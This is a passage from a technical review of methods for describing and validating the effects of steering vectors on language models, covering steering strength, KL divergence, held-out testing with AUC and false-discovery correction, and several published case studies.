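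Both studies measured logits on multiple-choice questions, and a small change in a logit often leaves the text unchanged. It would be wrong to conclude that a third of steered responses visibly show the opposite behaviour. But real reversals would make a description harder to find. Suppose a vector makes warnings more frequent by 50 percentage points on two thirds of the prompts and less frequent by 50 points on the rest. The score of "the answer contains a warning" is then

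Δ(d) = ⅔ · 0.5 − ⅓ · 0.5 ≈ 0.17

which gives no hint of how strong the effect is on any one prompt. A proposer that reads a few pairs from such a set would also find some of them contradicting the others.

A prompt can hide a vector's effect because the model already behaves that way without steering. If a description is true of a share p₀ of the unsteered answers, steering can raise that share by at most 1 − p₀. For example, a vector for formal language will do little to a summary of an academic paper, which is already formal. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, left out such cases when they measured how often steering works. Someone who doesn't yet know what a vector does can't filter out these prompts, so they need to use a wide range of prompts.

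The form of the prompt matters too. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, had a model continue the words "I think", which lets the vector determine the topic. That suits a vector for weddings or London, two of the topics they tried. It would be useless for a vector that affects refusals, since the prompt contains no request to refuse. Real or realistic instructions cover more behaviours, although each one also pulls the output towards its own topic and away from the vector's.

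If someone plans to use the vector in a particular setting, the prompts should come from that setting, including its system prompt. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message and found that vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly kept working, but less well on average. The vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both versions of the prompt.

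### Why the strength matters

For very weak steering, it is possible to calculate how little there is to find. Let p be the unsteered model's probabilities for the next token and q the steered model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart they are:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(t) log [q(t) / p(t)], summed over all tokens t

Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in the activation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses this matrix to study how far steering can shift a model's output. Adding αv changes the logits by roughly αJv when α is small, and the divergence is then approximately

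KL(q ‖ p) ≈ ½ α² Var(Jv)

where the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by p. Halving the strength therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

The divergences at each token add up over a response. If D is their expected total, Pinsker's inequality implies that no description can have a score Δ(d) above √(D/2). For example, an average divergence of 0.0001 per token gives D = 0.01 for answers of 100 tokens, so any description would be true of steered samples at most about 7 percentage points more often than of unsteered ones. A proposer with ten pairs of answers would have almost no chance of detecting a difference that small.

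Strong steering causes a different problem. Most models rescale the activation to a standard size before each step of processing, so when αv is much longer than h, little of h is left after rescaling. Since h carries the information about the prompt and the text so far, the model loses much of this information and tends to repeat itself. A judge will then correctly describe the steered samples as repetitive nonsense, but the same description would fit samples from almost any vector at that strength.

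Fan and colleagues studied the range between these extremes. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, using vectors for 150 concepts and the same 50 prompts for each. They then had a language model sort the responses into three groups: those that didn't express the concept, those that expressed it while still answering the prompt, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently. One concept was the use of emojis. When asked what machine learning is, a model with too little steering gave an ordinary answer, one with the right amount added a few emojis, and one with too much produced only a string of emojis.

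As the strength increased, the share of successful responses first rose and then fell. The range of useful strengths differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, the outputs went from no visible effect to incoherence within a narrow range of strengths, so an investigator who tries only two or three strengths could miss the useful ones.

Steered text can also be misleading even when it is fluent. Chalnev and colleagues built one vector that made a model write about London. At strengths well above the best one, the output lost its variety and covered only fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. A proposer that saw only these samples would probably describe the vector much too narrowly.

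### Three ways to set the strength

Under the simplest rule, the investigator rescales v to length one and sets α to c times the average activation length, for some chosen c. If v is at right angles to h, c = 0.8 turns the activation by about 39 degrees and c = 0.05 by about 3 degrees.

Published values of c differ widely. After looking at the quality of the output, Hiramatsu and colleagues chose 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for the middle layer of two models and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for the layer three quarters of the way through. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between descriptions of calm and stormy weather, tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 and found that coherence declined towards the top of that range. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) puts a value of about 0.038 at the level of noise. These experiments used different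 vectors and set-ups, so a value of c from one is only a starting point for another.

The right value seems hard to calculate from the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested whether steering works better when a vector's positive and negative examples are further apart inside the model, and found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours.

A second rule limits the damage to the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

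L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Chalnev and colleagues increased the strength of each vector until this loss was 0.5 above the unsteered model's. At that point, the typical probability of the correct next token is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of what it was. They chose this rule because models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others, and they needed an automatic setting for 50,000 vectors. However, the rule also limits vectors that change the output without damaging it. A vector that makes a model write perfect German would greatly increase the loss on English text, so the rule would keep it weak.

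The third rule fixes the KL divergence. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used it to give different vectors a comparable effect on the next token, averaged over several open-ended prompts. This seems the best starting point for an unknown vector, because it measures how much the output changes without assuming the kind of change. But the effect on the next token after the prompt can differ from the effect on the rest of the answer. The "To" vector of Sinii and colleagues acted mainly on the first word, so its divergence there would overstate the change in later words.

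A suitable divergence doesn't guarantee a useful effect. In the steering experiments in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), all seven successful cases had a divergence below 12, but so did twelve unsuccessful ones. A very high divergence is a good reason to reduce the steering strength, but the investigator still has to read some of the output when the divergence is moderate.

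It makes sense to use one of these rules to find a rough strength, generate a few answers at several strengths around it, and draft the description from the strongest one that still produces coherent and varied text. If the vector is already in use at a known strength, the description should be drafted at that strength, since one drafted at another might not apply.

Even at a good setting, some responses will be corrupted. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a language model to label steered answers as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched a human's in 94% of the cases checked. An investigator who doesn't know what a vector represents can't give the model a target concept, but can still ask it which answers are corrupted. It is best to remove each corrupted answer along with the unsteered answer to the same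 prompt, so that both sets cover the same prompts. If many answers are corrupted, lowering the steering strength is better than removing them, because the remaining prompts may be the ones the vector affects least.

### A worked example

Hiramatsu and colleagues used this procedure to describe unnamed vectors. They wanted to split a difference-of-means vector into parts with narrower effects. In one experiment, the positive texts were questions and answers from PubMedQA, a dataset about biomedical research, and the negative texts were general instructions and responses from the Alpaca dataset.

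Hiramatsu and colleagues matched each activation from the medical texts with the most similar activation from the general ones, subtracted the general activation from the medical one, and trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, which can be used as a steering vector. The training doesn't produce descriptions of what these vectors do, so the researchers had to find out by steering with them.

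To draft a description, they took ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, and generated answers of up to 128 tokens with and without the vector. They used the middle of their three strengths, which for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.8 times the average activation length. GPT-5.4 then read both sets of answers and inferred the concept the vector had introduced. For one vector at this layer, its description was "Cell-signaling and gene-regulation terminology".

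The paper explains the judge's task but doesn't give the prompt's wording. This makes the procedure harder to repeat, because the wording can determine whether a judge looks for topics or style, and whether it is allowed to answer that there is no clear difference.

They then tested the description on 128 other instructions. A cheaper model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it reflected the description. They discarded vectors that averaged 1.0 or below. This is a fairly lenient test, because a vector could pass even if the description fit only slightly more than half of the answers perfectly and the rest not at all.

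The score also uses only the steered answers, so a description such as "gives a helpful explanation" could get close to 2 points even if it fit the unsteered answers equally well. This is unlikely to matter for cell signalling, which rarely comes up in answers to general requests, but it could matter for a description of tone or format.

A separate experiment gives a better idea of what the vector does. Hiramatsu and colleagues generated answers to another 128 instructions, without steering and at all three strengths. For each instruction, GPT-5.4-nano named the most prominent concept that steering had added. It processed each instruction's answers separately, so any agreement between the concepts had to come from the answers themselves. The table shows some results for the four vectors they kept at this layer and for the original difference-of-means vector.

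| Description from ten instructions | Frequent concepts in 128 new cases | An unusual concept |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-signaling and gene-regulation terminology | cell signaling pathway (8), gene transcription regulation (3) | valid IP address regex |
| Medical treatment and procedure jargon | medical prophylaxis (13), medical treatment (5) | laundry detergent dosing |
| Frames the topic in terms of research studies and findings | inconclusive research findings (3), preliminary research findings (3) | race horse |
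| Clinical discussion of diseases and medical complications | liver cirrhosis (10), diabetes (8) | scars on Mars surface |
| None (difference-of-means vector) | mouse model (4), immune response (2) | venetian and cellular blinds |

The numbers for the cell-signalling vector look small because the judge used different words for similar things. Its list also includes "JAK-STAT signaling pathway", "calcium signaling pathway", "transcription factor" and dozens of other molecular biology terms. Hiramatsu and colleagues grouped the 128 concepts into eight clusters. Six of the representative concepts were about signalling, gene transcription or proteins that inhibit others, one was about lysosomes (compartments inside cells), and one was "repetitive gibberish text".

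Some of the odder concepts also support the description. "Epithelial cells in pearl formation" presumably came from a question about pearls that the steered model answered in terms of cells. Four of the 128 concepts mention gibberish or nonsense, one of them "nonsense scientific jargon". The word "terminology" in the description seems well chosen, because the vector adds cell biology vocabulary whether or not it makes sense in the answer.

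The difference-of-means vector gave much more scattered results. Many of its concepts were medical, but others included "two horses", "rapier attack roll" and "heavy traffic fuel consumption increase". To measure the scatter, Hiramatsu and colleagues turned each concept into a vector eᵢ with a text embedding model, which gives phrases with similar meanings similar vectors. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

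consistency = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

With n = 128, there are 8,128 pairs. The difference-of-means vector scored 0.205, and the four vectors from the autoencoder averaged 0.329, ranging from 0.248 to 0.381.

Hiramatsu and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the original vector mixes several concepts, which is plausible because the other four vectors have distinct medical meanings. But the judge had to name a concept for every instruction, even where steering may have changed little of substance. "Two horses" looks more like a detail of one answer than one of the vector's concepts. A low score can therefore reflect a mixture of effects, an effect that is absent on many prompts, or both.

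A high score is also ambiguous, because the metric rewards narrow effects. In another experiment, a difference-of-means vector built from unsafe and safe answers scored 0.504 at layer 13 of the same model, above the average of 0.438 for its parts. It scored higher because it had come to represent mainly cyberattacks, which is much narrower than the name "unsafe" suggests.

### Separating the method from the filter

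Filtering may also explain the autoencoder's higher scores. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only vectors whose descriptions were relevant to the dataset, scored above 1.0 and didn't duplicate one another. A description scores above 1.0 only if its vector has a similar effect on many instructions, which is close to what the consistency score measures. Filtering could therefore have raised the average even if the autoencoder had contributed nothing.

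To check this, they replaced the autoencoder's 16 vectors with 16 differences picked at random from its training data, then drafted descriptions and filtered as before. At layer 20 of Qwen, two of the random vectors passed the filter, with an average consistency of 0.187, slightly below the difference-of-means vector's 0.205. Filtering alone therefore doesn't explain the 0.329 in this case.

At least one random vector survived filtering in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In five of those seven, the surviving random vectors were more consistent than the difference-of-means vector, so filtering accounts for some of the improvement. The autoencoder still did better than random selection in six of the seven. It also produced 36 usable vectors, compared with 13 from the same number of random candidates.

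Hiramatsu and colleagues discarded vectors whose descriptions were unrelated to the medical texts. This filter makes sense for splitting a medical vector into medical parts. It is less suitable for finding everything a vector does, because unrelated descriptions may reveal side effects. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different random seed, one of the vectors at layer 20 had the description "Fabricated factual details". It passed the relevance test, but a stricter judge could easily have rejected it as unrelated to medicine.

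Their two experiments also used two ways of drafting a description. GPT-5.4 read ten pairs of answers together and wrote one sentence, while GPT-5.4-nano described 128 cases separately. Reading the pairs together makes it easier to find what they have in common, but ten may be too few. Describing each case separately, as Kempf and colleagues did before clustering the results, shows how often an effect occurs and reveals the exceptions. An investigator with the resources could do both and check whether the descriptions agree, as they broadly do for the cell-signalling vector.

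### Comparing opposite directions

An investigator can also steer the model in both directions, with +αv and −αv, and compare the results. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, did this to find the main ways a model's answers to a single prompt vary in style. They wanted to offer writers controls for qualities such as formality without having to choose the qualities in advance.

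For each prompt, they generated 30 unsteered answers at a fairly high temperature and averaged the activations over each answer, which gave 30 vectors. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They used the first two directions as steering vectors. They used the 30 answers only to find these directions, and the judge that described the directions did not see most of the answers.

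To label a direction, they generated new text with it at strengths of +0.6 and −0.6. They had found that the output stayed coherent up to about 0.75. (In their formula the strength multiplies a vector of length one, so it isn't comparable with the strengths Hiramatsu and colleagues used, which are multiples of activation length.) The judge, a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, read one text generated at each strength and named the most prominent difference in style. The prompt, which the paper prints in full, required a one-word answer that didn't mention the subject matter. The judge then decided which text had more of the quality, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

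In one example, the prompt asked for a message to a team about a successful project launch. The text from one end began "Hey Team!" and ended with a hashtag, while the text from the other end began "Greetings esteemed colleagues". The judge reasonably labeled the difference "Formality", but the second text is also far more pompous than a formal message needs to be, with phrases such as "unparalleled excellence". A one-word label could not also convey the pomposity, so a user who turned up the "Formality" control might be surprised by the result.

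Eight people rated how well the labels fitted the two texts, for two directions on each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, the model that gave the best results, 75.6% of the 320 ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Mallavarapu and Gu compared the ratings with the midpoint of the scale but didn't collect ratings of wrong labels for comparison. Two texts from opposite ends of a direction usually differ in several ways, and a vague word like "Tone" might fit many pairs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 75.6% reflects accurate labels.

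The same people had also listed the style controls they would like for each prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched something on these lists, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 between the text embeddings as a match. The result depends a good deal on that threshold. In one run where 62.5% of the labels matched, only 25% matched exactly.

On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, only 35.3% of the labels matched. Mallavarapu and Gu found that the directions with the most variation in this model had more to do with structure and formatting than with style. They suspect that the model's differences in style were in later components, which they did not examine. The judge gave labels that were about format or made no sense.

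Two problems contribute to the low figure. A label about format may correctly describe a direction that changes the format, and it counts as a miss only because people had asked for style controls. The incoherent labels, however, are failures of description. The prompt probably contributed to them by requiring one word for a difference in style, even when the two texts differed mainly in layout. For an unknown vector, it seems better to let the judge describe any kind of difference in a full sentence, or answer that there is none.

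### Unsteered or opposite?

The two comparisons measure different things. Let p₊, p₀ and p₋ be the shares of answers for which a description is true with the vector, without it and with its sign reversed. A comparison with unsteered answers measures p₊ − p₀. A comparison of opposite directions measures

p₊ − p₋ = (p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)

which adds the effect of the vector to the effect of removing the same quantity. If both effects go the expected way, the opposite comparison shows a larger difference at the same strength. This is useful for matters of style, where an investigator may not be able to increase the strength much before the text falls apart.

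The larger difference comes at a price, as three invented cases show.

| Case | p₋ | p₀ | p₊ | Compared with unsteered | Compared with opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector makes answers more formal, and its reverse makes them less formal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Only the reversed vector has an effect | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| A push in either direction makes answers repetitive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

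In the second case, a judge that compares answers steered in opposite directions would label the vector "formal", although adding it doesn't make the answers any more formal. The difference comes entirely from the reversed vector, but there is no way to tell this without unsteered answers.

A model's response to −v need not be the opposite of its response to +v. Hiramatsu and colleagues allowed for this when they tried singular value decomposition as another way of splitting up their vectors, since it leaves the sign of each direction undetermined. They treated +v and −v as separate candidates and drafted a description for each.

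The third case can be an advantage or a drawback of the opposite comparison. Repetition may result from pushing the model too hard in any direction, in which case ignoring it helps the judge concentrate on what is specific to this vector. But anyone who uses the vector will still get repetitive answers, and a description based on opposite directions would not mention the repetition. Comparing with unsteered answers reveals it, but not whether a random vector of the same length would also cause it.

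The unsteered comparison is usually the better default, because people who use a vector want to know how it will change the model's normal behaviour. When the effect is faint, the investigator can generate a third set of answers to the same prompts with the vector's sign reversed. The proposer can then draft candidate descriptions from the two steered sets, which differ most, and the verifier can measure p₊, p₀ and p₋ separately for each candidate.

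## Testing a description on new samples

A language model that compares two sets of answers will almost always find something plausible to write about them, even if the sets hardly differ. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare a small model with a copy trained to forget Harry Potter. On one prompt set, GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions, one for each topic. One specific and believable description was that the original model often endorsed maximising happiness, while the copy put more emphasis on following rules. None of the 135 descriptions passed when the researchers tested them on new answers.

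An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a proposer reads 20 steered and 20 unsteered answers and could notice any of 50 unrelated traits, such as opening with a question or mentioning a city. Each trait is present in half of all answers, and steering affects none of them. Any one trait has about a 4% chance of appearing in at least six more steered answers than unsteered ones. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The proposer would then report a trait that is more common in the steered answers it read, but the description would fail on the next 40 answers.

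The samples used to propose a description can't also confirm it, because the proposer chose the description to fit them. Held-out samples can, provided that the description is final before anyone looks at them. They should also come from different prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so if the proposer reads one and the verifier reads another, a peculiarity of that prompt can be mistaken for a general effect. Pope and colleagues kept all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split. This mattered most for a set of only 817 questions, for which they generated 20 to 100 answers each.

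A test also needs unsteered answers, which the 0-to-2 score of Hiramatsu and colleagues left out.

### A blind test

Pope and colleagues designed their procedure to find side effects of any change to a language model. They used three prompt sets:

- Persona has 135 categories of statements, such as agreeableness or interest in science, and asks the model whether it would say each one.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
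- BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish.

They first grouped the prompts by topic, so that the prompts in each group would be similar enough for a common pattern in the answers to stand out. For Persona, they used the dataset's existing categories. For the other two datasets, they clustered the prompts using text embeddings, with 15 groups for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

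For each group, GPT-5 read about 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the changed one, then described the difference in at most 100 words. Its instructions were to focus on content more than style or formatting. That focus suits a search for changes in values or knowledge, but someone studying an unknown steering vector might want to leave the instruction out.

A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, was the verifier. It read the description and one held-out prompt with its answer, then scored from 0 to 100 how well the answer matched what the description said of the original model rather than the changed one. Half of the answers came from each model, and the verifier's input did not show which model wrote each answer. With labels, it might have read the expected trait into any answer from the changed model. Each description received 80 to 400 scores, depending on the experiment. In the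 experiments on real changes, drafting and testing a description cost about nine US cents.

### AUC and the Mann–Whitney test

The next step is to decide whether the scores separate the two sets. In an invented example, the description is "steering makes the model warn about risks," and the verifier scores how well each of four steered and four unsteered answers fits it.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Steered answers | 90, 80, 60, 40 |
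| Unsteered answers | 70, 50, 30, 20 |

AUC is the probability that a random steered answer scores higher than a random unsteered one, with ties counting as half. Four steered and four unsteered answers make 16 pairs. The steered answers with scores of 90 and 80 each scored higher than all four unsteered answers, the one with 60 scored higher than three, and the one with 40 scored higher than two. The steered answer therefore scored higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 13/16, or 0.81.

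The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability that a useless description would do this well by luck. If the description were useless, any four of the eight scores would be equally likely to belong to the steered answers. There are 70 ways to choose four scores out of eight, and seven of them give 13 or more wins. The p-value is therefore 7/70, or 0.10, which is weak evidence despite the high AUC. The lowest possible p-value with these eight answers, from perfect separation, is 1/70, or about 0.014. With more answers, the same AUC would be much less likely to arise by luck.

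Pope and colleagues used the one-sided version of the test, which counts only differences in the direction the description claims. Some TruthfulQA descriptions were ambiguous about direction or had it backwards. The verifier could still use them to tell the models apart, but its scores were reversed, so the AUC fell below 0.5. The one-sided test rightly rejected these descriptions.

If the verifier answered only yes or no, the AUC would equal ½ + ½Δ(d), the same as the classification accuracy of Zhong and colleagues. Scores from 0 to 100 can also detect a small shift in every answer, which yes-or-no judgements tend to miss. Rare changes still produce a low AUC. If a behaviour appears in 3% of steered answers and never in unsteered ones, even a perfect yes-or-no verifier gets an AUC of only 0.515, so frequency and accuracy are worth reporting as well.

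### Correcting for many descriptions

Anyone who tests 135 useless descriptions and accepts those with p-values below 0.05 will accept about seven of them on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to prevent this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of M with a limit of (i/M) · q, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then accepts the description with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every description with a smaller p-value. The following example applies the procedure to six invented p-values with q = 0.05.

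| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.017 | yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.025 | yes |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.033 | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.042 | no |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.050 | no |

The second description slightly exceeds its own limit, but the procedure accepts it because the third is within its limit. The fourth would have passed if tested alone, but fails as one of six. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false descriptions among the accepted ones is at most 5%.

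Pope and colleagues applied the correction separately to each prompt set, also with q = 0.05. A "false" description here is one that doesn't help the verifier tell the models apart, so the correction protects against lucky results but doesn't establish that the description identifies what actually changed.

### Recovering known personas

Pope and colleagues tested the procedure on differences they had created themselves. The original model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the changed model was the same one instructed to answer like a certain kind of person without mentioning the instruction. They used 36 such personas, including a narcissist, a music lover, a supporter of gun rights and a believer in Hinduism. For each persona, they looked at the descriptions from the prompts written for the other 35, so the persona had to be detected through answers about something else. They repeated the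 experiment four times with newly drawn prompts.

In one example, the persona was a Hindu and the prompt asked whether the model would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The original model answered that it is, citing science, and added that as an AI it had no personal opinions. The changed model wrote about the Vedas (Hindu scriptures) and *dharma* (right conduct). GPT-5's draft description for this group of prompts stated that one model answered as a neutral AI and the other through "a Hindu-dharma lens".

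On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a description that passed the test. The mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out answers from the same group and 0.88 on answers from other groups. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked whether each accepted description specifically included the persona. In every run, at least one description did for every persona, but on average only 65% of the groups produced such a description.

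Success in every run is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because each run needed only one match among up to 35 descriptions. An investigator with an unknown steering vector would have a similar list, in which about a third of the descriptions miss the vector's main effect, and wouldn't know which ones were right. A theme that recurs across many groups would be a good clue to most of these personas, but a poor one to the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, which only 10% of the groups identified.

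Pope and colleagues suggest two reasons why some personas were hard to recover. The model seemed to avoid playing the personas opposed to LGBTQ rights or immigration, so the proposer had little to detect. Other personas, such as the atheist and the supporter of gun rights, appeared only when the prompt raised a relevant subject. More varied prompts could help recover the atheist persona, but probably not a persona that the model barely expresses.

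Some groups of prompts also brought out many more personas than others. Statements about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other personas, statements against LGBTQ rights 87%, and statements of conservative politics only 41%. These differences follow no obvious rule, which is another reason to vary the prompts.

### Accurate descriptions that miss the cause

The descriptions that failed to identify the persona still separated the models well.

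| Description | AUC within its group | AUC in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Does not identify the persona | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Pope and colleagues found that the second kind usually captured a related but less specific trait. The Hinduism example suggests how this can happen. Without a persona, the model often describes itself as an AI with no opinions, but with almost any persona it speaks as someone who has convictions. The description "Expresses personal beliefs instead of describing itself as an AI" would therefore separate the two sets very well, but it would work equally well for the Hindu, the gun owner and the music lover.

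A description of a side effect is still true, so testing it on more samples would only make the investigator more confident in it. The test measures how well a description distinguishes changed answers from unchanged ones, and a side effect can do that as well as its cause. Performance in other groups gives a hint about which one a description identifies, since the descriptions that identified the persona kept more of their AUC there. However, the scores of the two kinds overlap considerably, so the description with the highest AUC doesn't necessarily identify the cause.

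### Three changed models

Pope and colleagues also tested three models that other methods had changed. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with a version trained by distillation, which here means training on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. For the second model, they altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B by editing its weights directly. The third was the copy of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, and the mean AUC of those that did.

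| Change | Persona (135 drafted) | BOLD (50 drafted) | TruthfulQA (15 drafted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 (AUC 0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model stayed on the subject and analysed the question, while the original often drifted into anecdotes. The distilled model was also more likely to describe itself as an AI and to support human oversight. (The researchers had removed its preliminary reasoning from the answers, so the verifier couldn't simply look for that.)

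The edited model gave the most surprising results. It often turned an open question into a questionnaire with a rating scale, and it repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone lived when he died, so the edits had probably affected unrelated topics. The score on a standard benchmark, which measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" to each Persona statement, changed by only about 0.015 on average and would not have revealed these effects.

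For the unlearned model, the result depended on the prompts. The 135 descriptions from Persona all failed, even though each received 400 scores, more than in either of the other two comparisons. On BOLD, about ten descriptions passed. According to these descriptions, the model left sentences unfinished, gave vague answers or made more factual mistakes. None mentioned Harry Potter. BOLD prompts call for facts about people and institutions, so they are more likely than Persona prompts to reveal damage to factual knowledge. But the effect was small, since an AUC of 0.59 means the verifier ranks a random pair of answers correctly only 59% of the time.

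These experiments used persona prompts, training and weight edits rather than steering vectors. The same test works for a steering vector, since it needs only two sets of answers to the same prompts, but the success rates are less likely to apply. Every persona began as an English phrase, so a short correct description was sure to exist, whereas a vector found by optimisation might not have one.

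Anyone testing a steering vector also has to remove corrupted answers and choose the steering strength before the test. An investigator who tries several strengths on the held-out samples and reports the best result has used those samples to choose the strength, and needs new ones for the test.

Grouping the prompts could be especially useful for steering vectors, because their effects often vary from prompt to prompt. According to one description, the edited model turned entertainers into political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description's AUC was 0.88 on prompts about entertainers and 0.56 on other prompts. A similar gap for a steering vector would show that the effect is real but limited to certain subjects.

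### Several traits in one description

In one accepted description of the distilled model, the original model tells irrelevant stories, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses harmful ideas, while the distilled model reasons step by step and stresses its limits as an AI. The description makes at least five claims, and its overall AUC of 0.92 doesn't show which of them are correct.

Pope and colleagues point out that their test encourages descriptions that bundle several traits. Each additional true trait gives the verifier another way to recognise an answer, and a false one may do little harm if the true ones are enough. For example, if a vector only shortens answers, "shorter and more formal" might score almost as well as "shorter". They therefore treat an accepted description as evidence of a difference, but don't assume that every clause is accurate.

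They also shortened some accepted descriptions by hand and tested the short versions. Shortening a description of how the distilled model responded to narcissistic statements lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.75, so the removed details had been helping the verifier. The score for another description, about LGBTQ rights, went from 0.73 to 0.75, so its extra details had contributed little. Because the short versions still combined several traits, these results don't show which traits mattered.

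Pope and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the accepted descriptions into themes, such as "harm avoidance and honesty", to make the results easier to read. They didn't test the themes but suggest doing so in future work. For a steering vector, a more direct approach is to split each accepted description into single claims and test every claim on a further set of held-out samples. Zhong and colleagues cut their candidates off at the first comma for a similar reason. Some claims may be too weak to pass alone but still separate the sets well together. In that case, it makes sense to keep the combined description and note that its individual claims are uncertain.

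A related problem is that different groups of prompts often lead to the same description. Pope and colleagues periodically told the proposer which themes it had already covered and asked for something else. In a separate experiment on the distilled model, 117 of the 135 Persona descriptions passed with this instruction, with a mean AUC of 0.70, compared with 124 and 0.76 without it. A slight drop is expected, because the proposer had to pass over the most obvious differences. The instruction still seems worthwhile for a steering vector that changes the length of every answer, since most of the descriptions might otherwise be about length.

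### Picking the right texts from three sets

Gur-Arieh and colleagues devised a test that can show whether a description would fit other vectors equally well, which a comparison with unsteered answers can't do. They studied features, which in their work were individual neurons or directions found by a sparse autoencoder. They held a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model generated text, which has much the same effect as adding a steering vector.

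For each feature, the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", at four steering strengths, two positive and two negative. This gave 12 texts of up to 25 tokens each. The researchers produced 12 texts in the same way for each of two other features picked at random. The judge, GPT-4o mini, read the description and all three sets and had to choose the set that matched. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

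The random features act as decoys. A description such as "the text is repetitive" might fit all three sets, and then it wouldn't help the judge. Because Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched the features by KL divergence, the judge also couldn't just pick the set that steering had changed most.

They used this test to compare three sources of descriptions, with the same model writing up the evidence from each:

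- **Activating inputs.** The evidence is a handful of passages on which the feature is most active. This is the usual way to label features.
- **Projection.** The feature's vector v goes directly through the model's last step, w = W_U · LayerNorm(v), where LayerNorm rescales the vector and the matrix W_U turns it into a score for every token. The evidence is the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
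- **Token change.** The model reads 32 random passages with and without the feature amplified. The evidence is the tokens whose scores change most on average.

The table shows how often the judge picked the correct set, in percent. The margins of error are between two and three points.

| Features | Activating inputs | Projection | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer activations | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
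| Llama 3.1 8B, perceptron outputs | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, layer activations | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, perceptron outputs | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

On Gemma, descriptions based on output tokens did clearly better than those based on activating inputs. The advantage was small or absent in some other cases, and in GPT-2's perceptron layers the descriptions from activating inputs did no better than guessing. Combining the descriptions from all three sources generally worked best and raised the highest scores for features in Gemma's layer activations to about 66%.

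These percentages include lucky guesses, since a judge choosing at random would be right a third of the time. If the judge recognises the correct set for a share r of the features and guesses for the rest, its success rate is r + (1 − r)/3. A rate of 49.2% then gives an r of about 24%, and 56.5% gives about 35%. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, since the texts were short and half of them came from pushing the feature in the negative direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy. However, the judge did better than three graduate students who tried the same task on 100 features, so a more careful reader might not have scored much higher.

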